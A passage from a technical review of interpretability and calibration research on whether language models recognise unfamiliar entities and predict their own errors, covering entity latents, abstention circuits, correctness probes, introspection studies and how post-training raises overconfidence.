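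The latents might respond only to how predictable the text is, since the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the words before it. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07 at most) between the latents' activity and the probability of the current token. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because the latents are inactive on at least 97% of tokens, and a latent that rarely fires can have only a small correlation with token probability, even if it fires only on very predictable tokens.

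### From the base model to the chat model

The most important result about the origin of this signal came from applying the same directions to the chat model. The Gemma autoencoders come from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the base models' activations over pretraining text, and Ferrando and colleagues also chose their latents by studying the base models. If these directions control abstention in the chat model too, post-training has probably connected abstention to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

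The researchers asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Without steering, the model declined some of them. When they added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the template tokens that follow the question, the model declined almost every question of every type. The same intervention made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention slightly. In one example, it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

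A large enough disturbance in any direction might make a model decline to answer, so the researchers compared these results with steering by ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The strengths they used, from 400 to 550, were about twice the length of the activation. If the added direction is roughly perpendicular to the original activation, the steered activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with that direction, so little of the original remains.

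In one example, the output changed with the steering strength. The researchers asked the 2B chat model where Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born, and without steering it answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, it began describing him as a professional soccer player, and above 1,000 its text started to break down.

A removal test avoids this problem. Here the researchers changed every weight matrix $W$ that adds to the model's running activations:

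$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d\,d^{\top},$$

where $d$ now has length 1. This subtracts the part of each matrix that lies along $d$, so no component of the model can write in that direction any more. The altered 2B model declined far less often. This is better evidence that the chat model normally uses the direction, because it takes away an existing signal instead of adding one much stronger than the model would produce by itself.

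The effects were weaker in the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the unknown-entity direction increased abstention and removing it reduced abstention, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention.

Part of the effect may come from blocked recall. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry an entity's attributes from its name to the point where the model answers, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. In the 2B model, the unknown-entity direction reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random latents did. In the 9B model, its effect significantly exceeded that of only one of the ten, although the second-best unknown-entity latent exceeded nine. A steered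 model may therefore decline partly because it cannot retrieve the answer, not only because the direction signals that the name is unfamiliar.

The directions strongly influenced whether the model abstained, but had less effect on what it reported about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the 2B model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering shifted its answers as expected, but only slightly for unknown entities.

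### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a circuit that could explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant, uses recognition of a name to decide whether to answer. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the model's computation into features, which play the same role as latents, and traced which features pushed the model towards a particular next token.

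The first example was an unknown person, Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation format, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. During the second response, sports features made naming a sport more likely, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features favoured an apology.

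The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model declines by default. "Unknown name" features make it more likely to decline. They also seem to be active by default, because the separate parts of a name and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them. The model can answer only if something suppresses both groups of features.

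When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". To test this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin conversation, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features in the Jordan conversation, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

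Other results fit less well. Turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Familiarity with a name can also make the circuit fail. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan conversation were weakly active in the Karpathy one. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more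 active and the model declined to answer. Haiku apparently answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, without knowing a paper he had written.

The part of such a circuit that makes a model decline to answer responds to more than whether the model knows the answer. When a Claude Haiku model role-plays as a child, its "I don't know" features become more active, even on a question it would normally answer.

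All of these experiments used the finished assistant, so they cannot directly show when any part of the circuit formed. Even the pickleball answer came from the assistant with its conversation format removed, rather than from its base model. The best evidence that pretraining produces name recognition is that the Gemma experiments found it in base models. The default to decline more likely comes from post-training, because it depends on features for assistant conversations, a format that models see mainly at that stage. Gemma 2's developers also reported that including data that encourages the model to decline improved its factual accuracy.

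This leaves the origin of the "can't answer" features unsettled. Pretraining text contains many statements that something is unknown, so the features may predate post-training. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have built them from narrower features, as the Anthropic researchers suspect it did with Haiku's general "harmful request" feature. Ferrando and colleagues ran their abstention tests on chat models, so they did not establish whether the base model already had some connection between unfamiliar names and declining to answer.

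### Reading the whole question before the answer

Karpathy's case shows that a useful signal has to concern the answer to the particular question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, at the last template token before its answer. They excluded questions that the model declined and searched for autoencoder latents whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect answers. The best latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.73. On web text, it activates on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model seems to represent its own likely mistakes partly with a general concept of missing information. Because the autoencoder came from the chat model, this result does not show whether the concept was connected to the model's mistakes before post-training.

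Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a simpler method on several larger models, mostly post-trained ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

 They describe it in *No Answer Needed* (2025). First they recorded each model's activation at the last token of every question and then let the model answer. They averaged the activations for questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

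$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The score for a new question is how far its activation lies along $w$. The probe uses only the question, so it predicts whether the model will answer correctly before the model has written anything. These predictions were poor in early layers and improved until around the middle of the network, where they levelled off, much as the entity latents had.

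To test whether the direction generalizes beyond one dataset, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed it from trivia questions and used it as a probe on other subjects. They compared it with classifiers that saw only the text of the question, converted into numbers by a separate OpenAI model, and with the confidence that each model stated. On trivia, a text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe. On new subjects, the probe beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUC points on which country a city is in, 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people, and 4 to 15 points on Olympic medals. The direction therefore contains information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the text-only classifiers did not carry over from trivia. The probe's score also correlated strongly with whether models answered "I don't know" without being instructed to.

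The direction predicted success hardly better than chance on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that a model usually cannot predict its final answer before reasoning through the problem. It could also mean that models represent success at recall and success at reasoning in different directions, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest.

The highest scores come from the map of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. For each of three models, Aijaz and colleagues selected 5,000 facts, half known and half unknown, with equal numbers of questions in Arabic and English. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had generated any output, and tested it on held-out facts. The best layer reached an AUC of 0.953 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 in Gemma-4-31B. The Llama model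 still admitted ignorance far more often in Arabic than in English.

The task was an easy one, because the probes never saw weakly known facts and the unknown facts were only those with no right answer in eight samples. Aijaz and colleagues also ran several controls:

- With randomly shuffled labels, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so the probes were not merely fitting noise.
- The length of the question alone gave at most 0.58, and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60.
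- When the researchers matched known and unknown questions for length, the largest model's AUC was 0.831, compared with 0.890 before. Length, or something that goes with it, may therefore have contributed to the original score.
- Probes on layer 0, before the network has processed anything, also scored about 0.5. This control is less informative, because every prompt ends with the same template token, whose initial activation contains nothing about the question.

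These controls did not include a classifier that reads the question's text. The models also share most of their unknown facts, so the probes may partly detect questions that are hard for any model. It is also unclear how the signal changes with model size. It was weakest in the largest of these three models, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent signal in the largest model they tested, which has 70 billion parameters.

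### When the signal appears

The three models on the fact map had all been post-trained, and the researchers questioned them through their chat templates, so the high AUCs do not show that the signal came from pretraining.

Evidence from base models includes the entity latents, Ghosh and colleagues' probes for agreement among sampled answers, and the adapter that Wang, Hofweber and colleagues trained on an early Olmo 3 checkpoint. That adapter, however, evaluated completed answers rather than the question alone.

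*Does This Look Familiar to You?* (Park, 2025) offers weaker evidence about familiarity with whole documents. For each document, Park measured how similar each layer's activation was to the last layer's in the base model Qwen3-4B. These similarities differed between documents about well-known subjects from before the model's release and documents about later events, films and scientific papers. But the two groups also differed in subject and style, so the model may have processed them differently whether or not it had seen them before. Park reports no AUC for separating the groups.

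The clearest measurements across checkpoints are of a related property, whether a statement is true. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families. They built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". Each false answer was true of someone else, so the probe could not succeed just by learning which answers sound plausible. In Olmo 3 7B, the probe's AUC was 0.714 after 10,000 steps of pretraining, 0.849 at the end of the main pretraining stage and 0.889 in the released base model, which had also gone through midtraining, and post-training raised it further.

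Much of the signal was therefore present before the model saw the assistant-like text of midtraining. However, a truth probe can also improve because the model has learned more facts. A model that never learned where Darnell served cannot represent which statement is true, even if it represents the limits of its knowledge well. Comparisons between models of different sizes have the same problem. Wu and Wei found that the AUC in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 0.82 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.944 with 72 billion, but larger models also know more. The probes on the fact map avoid this problem because their labels come from each model's own answers.

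The signal may also appear at different times for different facts. In OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the developer of Olmo 3, the relation between a subject and an object was consistently linear in the activations once the two had appeared together at least 1,000 times in the training text, whether they reached that count early or late in pretraining. If name recognition develops similarly, it would spread from common names to rarer ones rather than begin at a single training step.

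A signal can also exist for some time before it affects the output. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the Pythia models through pretraining and tested whether they had the information needed to choose between a singular and a plural verb. At step 512, a probe could read from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's activations whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own predictions did not yet reflect this. The information did not yet lie along a direction that the output layer used. This result concerns grammar and not the limits of knowledge, but it shows that such a delay can occur within pretraining.

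The opposite mistake is to conclude that post-training created a signal because a probe reads it more easily afterwards. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed OLMo-2-7B for information that the model had to keep track of within a prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have added information to the activations, or it may have rearranged existing information into a form that a simple probe can read. The paper acknowledges that the comparison does not show which stage formed the representation. The rise in Wu and Wei's truth signal after post-training could have either explanation too.

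A more direct test would track the known-entity and unknown-entity latents across one model's checkpoints, relabelling the entities at each checkpoint according to what the model could then answer. This would separate growth in the signal from growth in the model's knowledge, but no such study appears to have been published.

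## Knowing oneself or knowing which questions are hard

A signal that predicts a model's mistakes may contain no information about that particular model. Language models in general learn famous facts more reliably than obscure ones, so someone with no access to a model can guess which questions it will miss.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions about well-known subjects and gets 45 right, then answers 50 about obscure subjects and gets 10 right. An outsider who can tell the two kinds of question apart, and who knows how often models miss each, gives every answer about a well-known subject 90% confidence and every answer about an obscure one 20%. These confidences are perfectly calibrated. Of the 2,475 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the outsider gives the right answer higher confidence in 1,800, equal confidence in 625 and lower confidence in 50, for an AUC of 0.85. Many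 of the probes and adapters described so far score about as well.

The outsider cannot pick out the 10 obscure questions that the model gets right. Doing so takes information about this model that nobody could work out from the question. Researchers call this privileged access or privileged knowledge. The distinction also matters for where an awareness of limits comes from. A model could learn from ordinary text that few people know where a minor footballer was born. But whether it has stored that birthplace is a fact about its own weights, which no text describes.

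### What an outsider can predict

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to the academic questions in MMLU were correct. The predictor answered "yes" or "no", and they used the probability of "yes" as its confidence that the answer was correct.

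When the predictor could see the response, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Qwen also knew more of the answers (83.5% on MMLU, against 78.3% for Llama), so it could better check a response. To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the response and had each predictor forecast success from the question alone. Llama then forecast its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen forecast Llama's with 78.2%.

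Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would score about as well as either model. If neither model learned to predict much beyond that average, their near tie is weak evidence about whether Llama has self-knowledge.

Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence for the outsider. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, with each model's name in the prompt. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers (AUC 0.867 against 0.835). It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, better than a copy trained specifically on Phi's answers (0.876 against 0.853).

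Part of this skill is checking answers. The general predictor's accuracy rose by 7 points when it saw which option the target model had chosen, compared with seeing only the question. Predictors trained on a single model gained only 4 points. With only the question, the general predictor was 2 points more accurate than the single-model predictors, which suggests that models tend to find the same questions hard. Removing the target's name from the prompt lowered the general predictor's accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, so it had also learned something about individual models, though from their track records and without access to their activations.

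The map of Arabic Wikipedia facts shows a similar overlap in what models don't know. Aijaz and colleagues compared models from different families using Jaccard similarity, the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in either. The sets of unknown facts had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.91, against 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. When the researchers used one model's unknown facts to flag another's, 76% to 99% of the flags were correct.

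Much of this overlap is due to the size of the sets, because every model missed between 67% and 93% of the facts in each language. Two models that each missed a random 85% would have a similarity of 0.74 for unknown facts and only 0.08 for known ones. Relative to chance, the models overlapped more in what they knew, with a measured similarity of 5 to 12 times the chance level for known facts and 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones. One model's list of unknown facts was still useful for predicting another's, since its flags were correct 4 to 22 percentage points more often than those of a rule that calls every fact unknown. The popularity of the subject predicted little, so an outsider needs a better guide to difficulty, such as another model's record.

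### Questions on which models disagree

When two models get mostly the same questions right, it is hard to tell whether a signal inside one of them reflects its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question, because either kind of signal would predict both models' success. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, separated the two possibilities using three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each target model, they trained several probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own activations at the end of the question, and the others used the activations of different models reading the same question.

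Across all questions, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, the probe on the target's own activations did better in all nine comparisons. When they added a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage on two of the three factual datasets was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC averaged over layers, and reached 0.081 at the best layers. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which they link to the retrieval of memories specific to each model.

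The test probably exaggerates this advantage. A probe trained on another model's activations learns to treat signs of that model's success as signs of the target's success, and those signs are always misleading on the disagreement questions. The target's own probe doesn't have this problem. But the problem arises only if the other model's activations contain something specific to that model, so the result is still evidence that model-specific signals exist.

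There was no such advantage in mathematics, even on the disagreement questions. This fits the poor performance of pre-answer probes on school mathematics, and it suggests that the signal those probes do find there mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A question's difficulty is a much less useful cue for predicting an arbitrary feature of an answer than for predicting whether the answer is correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the response or whether it would favour a short-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same record of that behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the second model. For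 GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. When they then changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, even though it had been trained to predict its old behaviour.

The advantage did not extend to properties of long outputs, and training in self-prediction did not help with related tasks such as avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, titled *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers wrote that it is easy to find experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

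Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then reporting the property they were asked about. As in the calibration theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, a model would then know what it will write, but not whether it is right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had tried a comparison closer to the present question, training models to predict both their own knowledge and another model's, with mixed results.

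*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict its own behaviour better than a model trained on different data can because of other differences between the two, without any introspection. A close relative of Llama might predict Llama's behaviour as well as Llama does. It also objects that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to models without that training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) disputes the second point. It found, on a purpose-built benchmark, that frontier models had privileged access to their own likely behaviour without being trained for it, though the ability did not transfer easily between tasks.

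The test with changed behaviour partly answers the first objection, because the model's predictions tracked its new behaviour. Later work suggests that this tracking depends heavily on the training labels. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour while that behaviour was changing, and controlled how often the labels matched its current behaviour. When at least 70% of the labels matched, the explanations fitted the current model better than the original one, but when 60% or fewer matched, they fitted neither.

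*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires that a model have privileged access and also represent something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". The paper argues that the self-prediction results meet the first condition but not the second, because a model that simulates its own answer does the same kind of computation as when it answers.

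Singh and colleagues also showed how easily a cue in the input can pass for introspection. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models had predicted labels derived from their own activations. The labels described how strongly a fact the model remembered competed with a false one in the prompt, such as Paris against Rome as the capital of France. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings of two of the names, taken before any processing by the network. For one of the labels, which had three classes, the classifiers were correct 57% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48% for the model itself. This is a more general form of the difficulty objection, because an outsider could predict the labels from the input even though they came from inside the model.

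Privileged access matters more than the second condition for knowing the limits of one's knowledge. A model that simulated its answer and found several candidates about equally likely would have useful information about those limits, even if it did not represent its own representations.

### The same model at two moments in pretraining

Two checkpoints of one model share an architecture and most of their training data, so comparing them largely avoids the objection that different models have different habits. Wang and colleagues, whose calibration figures for Olmo 3 and Marin 8B appear above, compared checkpoints to test whether a model's confidence changes with its knowledge, a property they call *persistent calibration*.

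They use *contrast set* to mean the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. Each question is equally obscure for both checkpoints, so an estimator that uses only the question has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on this set. To score higher, an estimator has to depend on something that differs between the two checkpoints.

Exactly one of the two answers to each contrast question is right, and the confidences have to take that into account. If the checkpoints have confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$, the adjusted confidence that the first is the correct one is

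$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 become about 0.73 and 0.27, and two equal confidences always become 0.5 each.

Wang and colleagues compared three main estimators on trivia questions. One was self-consistency, the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. The other two were adapters trained to rate a candidate answer from 0 to 9. They trained one adapter only on early checkpoints (10%, 20% and 30% of pretraining for the Olmo models, and the first three of six for Marin). They trained the other on the later checkpoints used for testing, but with different questions, to show how much better an estimator could do.

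They also ran controls in which an earlier checkpoint rated the later checkpoints' answers. The earlier checkpoint is an outsider because it has no access to what the model has learned since. The table below shows the results for Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Its last column gives the share of contrast questions on which the right answer received the higher confidence. Ties count as half, and facts the model had gained and facts it had lost are weighted equally.

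| Source of confidence | AUC, all questions | AUC, contrast set | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour the later checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.735 | 50% |
| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 67% |
| Adapter trained on early checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 70% |
| Adapter trained on the test checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.825 | 73% |
| Earlier checkpoint's probabilities | 0.896 | 0.806 | 76% |
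| Earlier checkpoint with the early adapter | 0.877 | 0.843 | 75% |

Across all questions, self-consistency scored about the same as the adapter trained on the test checkpoints (0.886 against 0.890), but it scored well below the adapter on the contrast set (0.760 against 0.825). Two estimators can therefore score about the same on an ordinary test and still differ in how well they respond to changes in what a model knows.

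Even 0.760 overstates how closely self-consistency followed individual facts. Marin's later checkpoints answer more questions correctly, so a rule that always favours the later checkpoint scores 0.735 on the contrast questions. With this advantage removed (last column), self-consistency picked the right answer 67% of the time.

The bottom two rows are harder to reconcile with self-knowledge. An earlier checkpoint judged the later answers better than the later checkpoints judged their own, even with an adapter trained on those later checkpoints. The contrast set stops an estimator from relying on how hard the question is, but the estimator can still rely on how plausible the answer is. Wang and colleagues suggest that different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes, so an earlier checkpoint will often rate the correct answer as more plausible than a wrong answer it would not have given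 itself. The gap between 0.760 and 0.825 shows that Marin's confidence could be better, but it doesn't show that a lack of self-knowledge causes the gap.

Marin on *Jeopardy!* was the least favourable case for self-consistency. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, self-consistency had a higher AUC on the contrast set than the earlier checkpoint. On the balanced measure in the last column, it scored higher in four of the six combinations, all with Olmo models, though sometimes by very little. For Olmo 3 32B, self-consistency picked the right answer on 68% of TriviaQA contrast questions and the earlier checkpoint on 64%. On *Jeopardy!*, both were right on about 66%.

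Pretraining alone therefore gives a model only a limited ability to track its own knowledge, and an outsider could supply most of the information in a base model's confidence. For Marin on all *Jeopardy!* questions, confidences reused from an earlier checkpoint had an AUC of 0.831, compared with 0.886 for self-consistency, so they achieved about 86% of self-consistency's improvement over chance. If anything, this figure overstates how much general difficulty explains, because an earlier checkpoint's confidences also reflect which facts this particular model happened to learn early.

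Contrast questions made up about 500 to 800 of the roughly 5,000 test questions for each pair of checkpoints. They are unusually hard to judge because they lie near the knowledge boundary, where a model is likely to be unsure. Even a model with good self-knowledge would therefore show part of the drop from the full set to the contrast set.

An outside verifier succeeds instead by knowing the right answer, so it becomes less useful as the model it judges comes to know more than it does. Wang and colleagues gave the contrast questions to the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues had built from Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA answers from Olmo 3 7B, it scored 0.808, slightly above the adapter trained on the test checkpoints (0.795). It scored below the adapter on Marin 8B (0.704 against 0.840) and Olmo 3 32B (0.727 against 0.827), and Qwen3-8B knew fewer of the answers to the contrast questions for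 those two models. However, the gap is smaller by the balanced measure, at 64% against 67% for Marin.

### What training on several checkpoints adds

An adapter trained on a single checkpoint can get the same reward in two ways. It can learn which kinds of question the model usually gets right, or a feature that is present when the model knows an answer. With several checkpoints, some questions appear with one answer labelled right and another labelled wrong, so a rule based only on the question no longer fits the labels.

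The benefit of training on three early checkpoints instead of one varied by model and dataset. For Marin on *Jeopardy!*, the extra checkpoints raised the contrast AUC from 0.562 to 0.759, and the balanced share of right answers rated higher from 62% to 70%. On TriviaQA, Marin's AUC rose from 0.642 to 0.806, but the balanced share stayed at about 61%, so most of that AUC gain apparently came from generally higher confidence in later checkpoints, not from better judgement of individual facts. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, the extra checkpoints made no difference.

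Training an adapter across several checkpoints gives it more answers to learn from and exposes it to more than one set of weights. Wang and colleagues tested these two factors separately, using adapters trained on the test checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. On *Jeopardy!*, one adapter trained across all the checkpoints reached a contrast AUC of 0.855. An adapter trained with several sets of weights but only one checkpoint's answers reached 0.841. Separate adapters for each checkpoint, trained on the answers from all the checkpoints, reached 0.833. Both factors helped, and exposure to several sets of weights helped more.

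A further experiment shows that an adapter's success on one checkpoint guarantees little about its success on the next. The researchers trained an adapter on two checkpoints at once, with correct labels for the earlier one and random labels for the later one. Its performance generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but did not suffer on the earlier one. Many combinations of features can predict correctness at a given point in training, and only some of them continue to work as the model learns.

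The features that the adapters found were also partly specific to a subject. When the researchers applied the adapter trained on TriviaQA answers from Olmo 3 7B's test checkpoints to biomedical questions, its contrast AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.691, and it lost most of its lead over the adapter trained on early checkpoints (0.680). Self-consistency, which involves no training, also fell, from 0.733 to 0.602, so biomedical answers may be harder to judge. But if the adapter had learned a general signal that the model knows an answer, its lead over the early-checkpoint adapter should have carried over to medicine.

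## What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, included two plots of confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's did not. The plots compare the model only before and after post-training, so they do not show which stage of post-training caused the change.

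Researchers have since found the same change in many open models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Calibration error rose from 0.02–0.07 in the base models to 0.33–0.66 in the post-trained ones. Accuracy changed by at most 3 points, so nearly all of the increase came from changes in confidence. On GPQA, a set of expert-level questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

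An increase like this could either obscure the base model's information about its limits or remove it from the output. Suppose a base model gives 80% confidence on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 40% on questions it gets right 40% of the time. If post-training raises these confidences to 99% and 95%, the model is badly calibrated, but its confidence is still higher on the questions it gets right more often. If both confidences become 97%, the difference disappears from the output, and only the activations could still contain it. Calibration error is large in both cases and does not distinguish them.

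### Why the objective matters

Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and its first candidate answer is right 70% of the time and its second 30%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer with a probability of 0.7, the calibrated value. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) contrasts this loss with rewards, which a model can raise without matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right.

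Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the first with a 70% chance of being right and the second with a 30% chance, and training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which rises until $p = 1$. A calibrated model, with $p = 0.7$, earns an average of 0.58 points per question, while a model that always gives the first answer earns 0.70. The usual algorithms limit how far a single update can move the model, but many updates in the same direction can still bring it close to certainty.

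DPO has a similar effect by a different route. For each pair of responses, a preferred one $w$ and a rejected one $l$, its loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant and

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, so $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out that the loss falls as $\Delta$ grows, however large $\Delta$ already is. Increasing $\Delta$ therefore lowers the loss even when both responses are about a person the model knows nothing about.

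That argument assumes judges always prefer the same response. If they prefer $w$ only 70% of the time, the loss has a minimum, at $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$. But with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $\Delta$ is about 8.5 there, and the odds of $w$ over $l$ have grown by a factor of about 4,800, which turns a modest majority among the judges into near-certainty in the model. Training can also widen the gap by making the rejected response rarer and moving the probability to some third response, so the theory does not predict how confident the model will be in the preferred one.

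Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss, so it should do less harm. It did in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral-7B comparison, but the evidence from other models is less favourable.

### Confident errors at each stage

TÜLU 3 is an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a checkpoint after every stage. Huang and colleagues tested the series that starts from Llama-3.1-8B on 22,267 factual questions. They had each model write its most probable token at every step and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as its confidence in the answer. They counted an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

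| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, from 63 to 852. But confident right answers also nearly quadrupled, because the post-trained models were confident far more often. A calibrated model should get fewer than 5% of its confident answers wrong. The base model meets that standard, but the final model misses it by a wide margin, getting about three times as large a share wrong as the base model.

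Supervised fine-tuning doubled that share before any preference or reward objective was applied. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to its loss function, which treats one exact token as correct and penalises probability placed on others. But the pretraining loss does this too, so it can't fully explain the increase. A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning datasets are small and developers often train on them more than once. A model can then fit the training answers more closely than it fits new ones, as overtrained image classifiers do.

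Some of the confidence that post-training adds may be harmless. A base model's token probabilities reflect doubt about wording as well as facts, and fine-tuning on short answers removes much of the doubt about wording. That would raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike, but it would not make a calibrated model wrong on 13% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence.

Answer style can also hide overconfidence. In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model wrote full sentences of around 11 tokens instead of 3, and normal variation in the choice of words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

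Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The base Llama-3.1-8B makes 38 confident errors in one comparison and 63 in another, and Mistral-7B becomes less accurate after post-training in one table but more accurate in another. Confident errors rise with post-training in all of these comparisons, so the finding that they increase is more reliable than any particular ratio.

Whether calibration gets worse at each stage also depends on how confidence is measured. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error on the trivia questions of TriviaQA at three stages of Olmo2-7B, an open model from the same institute. For the average token probability of an answer, the error rose from 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the error for the confidence the model stated in words fell from 0.300 to 0.227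 and then 0.205, which was still poor. The error for confidence based on agreement among sampled answers also fell, from 0.258 to 0.191. Token probabilities were therefore by far the best calibrated of the three measures after supervised fine-tuning, but slightly the worst after reinforcement learning.

### Different training on the same questions

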